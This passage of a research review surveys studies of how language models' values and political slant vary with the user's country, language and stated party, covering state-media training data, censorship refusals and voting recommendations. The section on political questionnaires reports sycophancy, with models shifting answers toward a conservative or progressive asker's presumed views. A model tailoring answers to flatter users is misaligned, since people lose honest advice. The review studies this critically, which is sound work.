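The judges in the audit also knew which country the user came from, and might have read the same advice as more collectivist if they thought it was for someone in India. The Nigerian prompts offer a way to check this, because they were all in English and the judges always knew the country. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average score from 4.17 to 3.78, so the models did respond to the cue, at least in this case.

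The outcome measures could explain much of the remaining difference. Suppose a model tells a woman to keep her job. Once she mentions Nigeria, it still tells her to keep the job, but to ask a respected aunt to speak to her husband first. The second reply gives more weight to family, so it should score lower on individualism. But it takes the same position on whether married women should work, so Pourdavood's measure would show no shift.

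Pourdavood's average may also understate how much the answers shifted, because a move towards traditional values lowers the score on some survey questions and raises it on others, and the two can cancel out. This can't be the whole explanation, given how many positions did not change at all. Most plausibly, mentioning a country changes the emphasis of the advice more than its substance, and some models adapt more than others. Researchers could test this by having judges who don't know which country was mentioned score the same replies in both ways.

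In the audit, the average score rose or fell depending on which country the user named. With the cue in English, it was 3.05 for India and 4.40 for Germany, compared with 4.23 when the user named no country. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the advice was still too individualist for most places, on average 0.76 points more so than local survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers.

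The survey comparison is the weakest part of the audit. It matches each dilemma to a single survey question, using attitudes to divorce, for example, as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage. It reports national averages for respect for authority of 1 in China and 5 in Mexico, the two ends of the scale, which would require everyone in each country to give the same extreme answer. The scores look more like rankings relative to other countries. If so, the size of the gaps means little, and the result for Japan is doubtful too.

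The audit also tested the effect of language by machine-translating the dilemmas. When both versions named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by about the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. These differences are small compared with the effect of naming a country, and their statistical significance is borderline after accounting for the testing of three models.

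### Writing style

A model's defaults can also affect how people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to complete four short writing tasks in English. Participants wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Around half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept each one with a keypress.

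The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. The average similarity between the two groups rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. A program trained to tell Indian from American authors was right 90.6% of the time without the suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave emails, which contain few references to food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food. Indians who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With the model's suggestions, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

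There is weaker evidence that Indians moved towards American style, rather than both groups moving towards the model's. Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and then did the reverse. Similarity rose in both cases, but the effects were small (0.22 and 0.12). Suggestions supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', so the Indians' heavier use could explain some of the difference between the two effects. The statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although they came from only 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

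A later experiment found that the influence can run in either direction. It used complete email drafts and compared Japan with the United States, so it was not a direct replication. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American workers write three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one without help, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, softened requests and similar markers per 100 words.

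Without help, the Japanese workers used more of these markers than the Americans. The direct draft lowered the Japanese workers' count by 3.70, and the apologetic draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90. Drafts closer to the writers' own style changed the counts by only 0.23 for the Japanese and 0.53 for the Americans. This difference arises partly because, on average, more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so the counts changed more for people whose own style was further from it.

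Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed as much as possible, so the effects in everyday use are probably smaller. Whether AI help makes an email sound more American depends on the style of the draft. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote much more indirect drafts when the prompt was in Japanese, so a Japanese worker who asks in Japanese may not get an American-sounding email.

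## Why does the same model express different values in different languages?

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compared Claude's conversations in 20 languages and found that Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic doesn't yet know why. Social scientists have studied a narrower difference between languages, in how favourably models describe a country's government, and have traced at least part of the cause to the text that models learn from.

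### Reducing 339 values to four axes

The study started from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues identified in *Values in the Wild*. That list was hard to use for comparing languages because it was so long and three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. Anthropic's researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which reduced the list to 339.

They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a conflict with a friend. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

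Next, the researchers looked for values that occur together. Answers that Claude labelled "warm" were often also "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". A single axis from warmth to rigour can therefore summarise many labels. The analysis produced four such axes.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that leaned furthest each way |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / harm reduction, responsible guidance | Arabic / English |
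| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility / results orientation, optimisation | Dutch / Indonesian |

People who write in Hindi may want different things from people who write in Russian, so the researchers controlled for task, topic and the user's own values. The values Claude expressed still differed by language, most of all on warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful, and more often praised people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests that if a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each showed Claude an identical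 business plan, its comments could leave them with different ideas of how good the plan is.

### How much can the four axes tell us?

The three models differ slightly along the same axes. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If the scores follow bell curves of similar width, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, so a user could easily have several conversations with each model before noticing a difference.

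The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remains after adjusting for task, topic and user values. Two languages could therefore match on all four axes and still differ in, say, how often Claude appeals to duty towards one's family. The two ends of some axes can also occur together. Depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution, though more warmth tended to come with less rigour.

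The labelling is a bigger worry. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the models studied. If it mistakes ordinary Hindi courtesy for warmth, Claude will look warmer in Hindi even if it treats Hindi speakers the same as everyone else. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but according to The Decoder, the company does not rule out some remaining bias.

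The conversations also came from different people. Someone who opens with a joke or a long greeting may get a warmer reply in any language, and adjusting for topic and stated values won't fully remove that effect. A cleaner test would send the same message in every language. In the audit of personal dilemmas in the previous section, which did this, the local language made Claude's advice only slightly less individualist. Individualism differs from warmth, so the two results are compatible, but the small shift is a reason not to assume that every value changes with the language.

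Anthropic suggests some possible causes. Some languages have far more training text than others, and training Claude to express consistent values may work better where text is plentiful. The kind of text also differs. If much of a model's training text in one language is professional writing, the model may learn the values of that writing along with the language. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. The study can't distinguish between these causes.

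### Following state media into a model

Outsiders can't inspect the training data behind ChatGPT or Claude, so they can only link an answer to its source indirectly. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026) that governments that control the media also influence language models, because the models learn from what those media put online. They base this on six studies, five of which concern China.

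They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages, for text that the state had scripted or curated. They compared the pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked samples of the matches and judged that at least 85.6% involved copying, even among pairs just above the threshold.

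About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching pages in the corpus.

Waight and colleagues also found 12 times as many pages matching state text as pages matching text from Chinese Wikipedia. They give a higher ratio of about 41 to 1, but it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site.

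A company might have filtered out such text before training. To check, the researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave commercial models the first half of each to continue. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced a near copy of the second half for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They reproduced these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were therefore probably in the training data, but this doesn't show whether they influenced any opinions the models express.

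The team repeated this test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test, because the team explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers.

### The training experiment

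Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on Chinese documents. One version was trained on state-scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. Each version then received the same instruction tuning in English.

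The researchers put 144 political prompts about China to each version and to the original model. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government, so a score of 50% would mean that the extra training had made no difference. After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. (This figure is how often its answer was the more favourable one, and doesn't tell us by how much.)

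The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so than the scripted news. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version further trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version further trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

Scripted news in Chinese also affected answers in other languages, including English. Apart from simplified Chinese, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. This suggests that what a model learns from text in one language is only loosely tied to that language's tokens.

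How far the result applies to commercial models is uncertain. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese documents last, and later training data tends to influence models more. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it reproduces how companies train their models. They got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

### Asking commercial models in two languages

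If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

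When models replaced people as judges, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was larger for each company's more capable model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

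These tests change only the language of the prompt, so the language caused the difference in the answers. The tests alone can't show why.

The researchers repeated the comparison with questions real people had asked, 822 in Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations and 130 on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and all four models were again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT, half were for text to use in school essays or work tasks, so any slant could easily reach readers who never used the model.

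The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. It used 4,941 prompts, about 134 per country, to ask four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. This part of the evidence is correlational, because researchers can't assign levels of press freedom to countries.

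The pattern persists in newer models. *Model Audit*, also on the companion website, covers nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. For the comparison across countries, the team reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. Unlike the original study, the reruns left out any prompt that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts in the comparison across countries and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the models' results are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

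### Could something else explain the gap?

Waight and colleagues say that no single study is conclusive and that each result has other possible explanations, some of them harmless. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together.

An alternative explanation is that people who write in Chinese tend to be more positive about China than people who write in English, with or without a government script. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because scripted news had a larger effect in the training experiment than other news about similar events. But ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable to China, so some gap would probably exist even without the scripts. It is hard to say how much of that gap the state is responsible for, because censors have also removed critical posts from the ordinary Chinese web.

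A similar argument doesn't explain the gap for the 37 countries. If people everywhere wrote warmly about their own country in their own language, the gap should also appear in countries with a free press, and it doesn't. The pattern also did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the gap isn't due to some languages producing more positive answers in general.

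Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more text online per speaker, and companies may put more work into how their models behave in those countries' languages. A correlation across 37 countries can't fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of press freedom, so the causal argument depends heavily on the Chinese case.

None of this requires a plan to influence AI. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but predicts future attempts.

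### Training text or deliberate post-training?

Developers can also shape political answers on purpose. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a public service. Comparing Chinese and American models in both languages helps separate the effect of these deliberate choices from that of training text. The effect of training text should be stronger when the prompt is in Chinese, whoever built the model. Deliberate restrictions should show up mainly in Chinese models, in both languages.

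In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects the Chinese government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

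All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as we would expect if training text plays some part. But this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so it is hard to attribute to weaker technology or a general habit of refusing. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

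Besides refusing, a model can show bias through the stance it takes when it answers. Lim and Röttger (2026) examined this stance in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They gave two American and two Chinese models 36,000 writing tasks each, such as a letter to one's boss or the outline of a report, on 60 political issues from American and Chinese news. Half of the prompts were in English and half in Chinese. A model judge then classified each text as favourable, neutral or critical towards the issue. The table gives the results for the issues that concern China.

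| Model | Favourable in English | Favourable in Chinese | Critical in English | Critical in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

Switching to Chinese roughly doubled or tripled the share of favourable texts, including for the American models. In English, DeepSeek-V3 was critical about as often as GPT-4o-mini. Over all 60 issues, the prompt language had a slightly larger effect than the model's country of origin (0.0663 against 0.0559, on a measure that is 0 when two sets of stances are identical). Language mattered more on many issues about China, and origin mattered more on most issues about the United States.

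Together, the two studies suggest that bias in refusals and bias in tone have different causes. Refusals depend mostly on who built the model and cluster on censored subjects, which suggests deliberate restrictions. DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions, while DeepSeek-V3 refused fewer than 4% of Lim and Röttger's writing tasks on China in either language. The tone of the answers depends more on the language. It changes in American models too, whose developers have no duty to please Beijing, which is consistent with an effect of training text.

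DeepSeek's later models fit this division less neatly. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts, and the result held in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time. *Model Audit* attributes this small gap to English answers that are already strongly pro-China. For example, they describe the political system as "whole-process people's democracy".

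*Cross-Model Audit* deals with this problem by also comparing different models' answers in the same language and placing all the models on one Bradley-Terry scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most pro-China model in both languages. Its odds of being judged more favourable to China than an average model were about 40 to 1, which means it would be judged more favourable in about 98 of 100 comparisons.

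A model that repeats official phrases in English may have been deliberately post-trained to do so, but its pretraining text could also be the cause. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text in pretraining than American companies do, and in the Llama experiment some of the effect of Chinese text carried over into English. Comparing a base model with its finished version in both languages would be a more decisive test. Any slant already in the base model would have to come from the pretraining text, and any that appeared only in the finished version would come from post-training.

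### Good manners or worse service?

Users probably want some of a model's answers to vary by language. Speakers of different languages expect different levels of directness when someone criticises a stranger's work, and an answer that sounds helpfully frank in Russian might be rude in Hindi. The language of a question can also be useful information, since someone who asks in Danish when to vaccinate a baby most likely wants the Danish schedule.

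Politeness is no reason for a model to give different answers in different languages about whether China is an autocracy, even though the question may be contested. Nor is it a reason to point out a flaw in a business plan in one language but not another. If the plan leaves out the cost of rent, the model can say so warmly in Hindi and bluntly in Russian. If it mentions the omission only in Russian, the Hindi speaker gets worse advice.

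Researchers can't distinguish these cases with Anthropic's axes, which measure the values an answer expresses, not whether it mentions the missing rent. They could find out by planting the same errors in plans written in many languages and counting how many each reply mentions. This test would be especially useful for Arabic, where Claude was briefest and most deferential, while it was most cautious and thorough in English. Arabic speakers may prefer shorter answers with fewer warnings, or Claude may be serving them less well.

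Claude's constitution doesn't specify how values like warmth and caution should vary between languages, and Anthropic says it doesn't know what variation users want. Anthropic proposes asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, then checking whether their answers are related to the values Claude expresses. Satisfaction alone would be a poor guide, because users have no reason to complain about a problem Claude didn't mention, such as missing rent.

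## Do language models lean left or right?

Language models usually answer political questionnaires more like people on the left than people on the right. Many studies have found this since ChatGPT appeared, and people often cite it as evidence that developers build their own politics into their models. But the lean depends heavily on how researchers measure it. It can reverse when the user claims to be a conservative, and it often differs when a model has to write an essay or name a candidate.

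### Questionnaires and who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, suspected that part of the lean was a response to the people running the tests. Models are prone to sycophancy, shifting their answers towards what the user appears to believe or want to hear. If a model infers that a questionnaire comes from a left-leaning academic, sycophancy may explain some of its left-wing answers.

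The study gave three questionnaires to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Pew's Political Typology quiz has 25 questions. The third questionnaire used 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, which also supplied answers from Democrats and Republicans. The main experiment collected 30,990 responses.

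All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when given no information about the asker. On the Political Compass, where −2 is furthest left and 2 furthest right, they scored between −1.23 and −0.42. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the 1,540 Pew questions, as measured by the Wasserstein distance that Santurkar and colleagues also used. On the 293 questions that divide the parties most, the share was 75% to 82%.

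A tendency to agree with statements can't explain the left lean. On the Political Compass, agreement counts as right-wing for 36 statements and left-wing for only 20, so a model that tended to agree would score slightly to the right.

The researchers then took the 500 Pew questions with the largest gaps between the parties and added a sentence before each one: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the asker was a progressive Democrat.

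| Asker | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

For the conservative Republican, the share fell by between 28 and 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also moved to the right half of the Political Compass, while GPT-4o stayed in the left half, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. For the progressive Democrat, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points.

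A model could read the added "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in that role, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. But they found a smaller shift in the same pattern when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the progressive Center for American Progress. Those introductions don't give the model a role to play, so at least part of the effect looks like adaptation to the asker.

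### Is the default lean itself sycophancy?

Törnberg and Schimmel measured a shift in the models' answers eight times as large for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. They suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning asker, so the words "progressive Democrat" add little information. A simpler explanation is a ceiling effect. A model that starts out closer to Democrats on 75% of the questions can rise by at most 25 points but fall by as many as 75.

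The shares in the table fit this explanation well, because the two cues had almost the same effect relative to how far each could move the models. If we take the midpoint of each reported range, the progressive cue moved the models 58% of the way to the 100% ceiling, and the conservative cue moved them 61% of the way to the 0% floor.

The eightfold ratio also depends on how the researchers measured the shifts. They counted a fall in the distance to Democrats as a shift to the left, and a fall in the distance to Republicans as a shift to the right. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right. Democrats split (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) among them, Republicans split (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and the model picks the second option.

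If the progressive cue moves the model to the first option, its normalised distance to Democrats stays at 0.25, so the shift counts as zero. If the conservative cue moves it to the third option, its distance to Republicans falls from 0.40 to 0.27. The model moves one step in both cases, but the measure records only the step to the right.

Something like this probably happened in the experiment. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive cue did not change the models' mean distance to Democrats. But in the main run, the same cue clearly increased the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

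Models with a stronger default lean also shifted further right for conservative users, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this counts against the idea that models resist them, but acknowledge that a ceiling would produce the same pattern. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. Some correlation would also be expected anyway, because the shift is calculated partly from the default score.

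For more direct evidence, they asked each model to name the option the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer to the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' preferred option 87% of the time for the progressive Democrat and 19% of the time for the conservative Republican.

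When a political question comes without other context, the models therefore associate it with someone who wants a left-wing answer. This doesn't show that the association causes their own answers, because a model that treats an answer as the reasonable one may also predict that the person asking wants it.

Other results in the study suggest that the imagined asker is not very left-wing. When the models described the person most likely to be asking, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar. But on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed this person at 3.9 on average, almost in the middle.

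If the default lean were mostly sycophancy towards an academic, it should shrink when the asker is someone else. The researchers tried an "ordinary American", a student and a retiree. On average, the largest of the resulting shifts was only about 7% of the shift for a conservative Republican. GPT-5 was the most responsive, moving right for the ordinary American about a fifth as far as it did for the conservative.

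Models clearly adapt when a user states a party, but most of their default lean seems to remain when a user doesn't. Törnberg and Schimmel call the lean real under the usual prompts. They claim that a single prompt can't measure it neutrally, and the size of the shifts supports this claim.

### From questionnaires to essays

The models mostly recognised a researcher by the multiple-choice format. Two Scandinavian studies show how much difference that format might make.

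Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several widely used models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish general election, which matches people's opinions with those of politicians (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). The test placed all the models at the centre or to the left of it, near parties such as the Social Democrats.

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six models writing tasks about political proposals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 proposals, most of them from online voter guides, with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech, a letter or an opinion piece. Each combination had a neutral prompt, one that asked for a text in favour and one that asked for a text against. This made 148,302 prompts across the six models, and nearly all of them produced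 a usable text.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text by how far it supported or opposed the proposal, and the researchers converted the labels to a scale from 2 (entirely in favour) to −2 (entirely against). Human coders have not yet finished checking the labels. For 97 of the proposals, the researchers compared each model's average score on the neutral version with the positions of the eight parties in parliament. The table shows the average distance to four of these parties, ordered from left to right.

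| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any of them. Claude was as far from the socialist Left Party as from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. The university's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents Grok as the only model that stood out.

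A place in the middle is weaker evidence of centrist views than it seems, partly because of how the voter guides score the parties. They score a party's position on each proposal as −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so it would be nearest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's ideology. This matters most for the GPT model, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

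The neutral prompts may also have encouraged agreement. One of them, for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", sounds like a request for arguments in favour. None of the models wrote mainly critical texts on any proposal. On average, the five models other than Grok favoured both introducing a third legal gender (0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), although these proposals are politically opposed. A model that supports left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will score as centrist.

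Grok's differences from the other models are harder to explain by wording, because they lean right whether or not the proposal does. Grok leaned against a third legal gender (−0.46) and almost always supported repealing the act (1.92). It also supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (1.22), while the other models were neutral on average (−0.03). Yet across all the proposals, Grok was as close to the Social Democrats as to the centre-right Moderates. An overall score can therefore look centrist even when a model takes clear sides on migration, crime and gender.

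Explicit instructions had a much larger effect than any default lean. Each model complied at least 97% of the time when the prompt asked for a text against a proposal, and between 83% and 93% of the time when it asked for one in favour.

The centre also differs between countries, so the same text could count as centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar US study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest this is partly because Sweden is generally further left than the United States, for example on taxes and welfare.

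Not all tests of longer answers find balance. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post investigation of six models. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The result for GPT-5.5 is surprising because OpenAI's model produced the most balanced writing in the Swedish study. The two tests differed in language, questions and scoring, and any of these could explain the different results.

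### Making a model pick a candidate

The most extreme results come from a test before the 2026 American midterm elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"; 林, 2026) reports that a research team called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. Convovo gave the models only the name of each race and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The models could search the web for other information. Convovo asked about each race three times, which gave 1,437 answers per model.

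When they named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals (313 for GPT and 375 for Grok). Across all answers, including refusals, GPT recommended a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok recommended a Republican 66% of the time. The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) therefore overstates how often Grok recommended a Republican.

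A forced choice also shows which way a model leans, but not how strongly. A model that rated the Democrat very slightly higher in every race would recommend Democrats 100% of the time, just as a committed partisan would. The 97% and 92% therefore show that each model leaned the same way in almost every race, but not that either strongly favours a party.

The lean may also come partly from the models' sources. IBTimes UK reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and news outlets that have content deals with OpenAI. Convovo later turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Since the search setting and the prompt both changed, the results can't show which change made Grok refuse.

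An experiment during Japan's February 2026 election provides clearer evidence that a model's sources affect its answers. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions, and attributes this to the sources the models could access. If this is right, a model's voting advice could change with its search tool, even if its training stayed the same.

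林 reports that OpenAI objected to the American test. The company told the news site TechCrunch that tests through the API, the interface software developers use, don't represent what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo's own findings support this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question.

In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans used real accounts to ask ChatGPT election questions in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, although the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when ChatGPT's memory was on.

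The objection is fair for ChatGPT, but other companies build products on the API, and their users may never encounter the ChatGPT app's safeguards. A voting-advice service that required the model to give a single name could get answers much like Convovo's. The test is best understood as a warning about such products.

### What readers notice

All these studies rely on a researcher's or another model's idea of what counts as left or right. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and a colleague instead had Americans rate the slant of models' answers to contentious political questions. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by the colleague, describes the results and covers the major models released by late summer 2025.

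Even Democrats thought that almost all the models leaned left on these questions. This is more persuasive than the same judgement from Republicans, because people tend to see their own side's views as the sensible middle. But the ratings measure perceived slant, which depends partly on where readers think the middle is. A reader may see a left-wing slant in an answer that only reports a fact that is awkward for the right.

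The public rated Grok the most left-wing model, and it also leaned left more often than not in the Washington Post's test. But the public's rating is hard to reconcile with Grok's Republican recommendations a year later, or with its texts on migration in the Swedish study.

The results may differ because Grok changed, since these studies used different versions. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, points out in the Chalmers press release that Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, has said he wants the model to be closer to his own views. The tests may also measure different behaviours. A model could recommend Republicans when it has to choose and still give mostly left-leaning arguments in response to open questions. Researchers would need to run all the tests on the same version of Grok to tell these explanations apart.

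### What the developers test

Developers run their own tests, mostly for one-sided treatment of users and topics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, that range in slant from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded".

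GPT-5 then grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of an issue that has several
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

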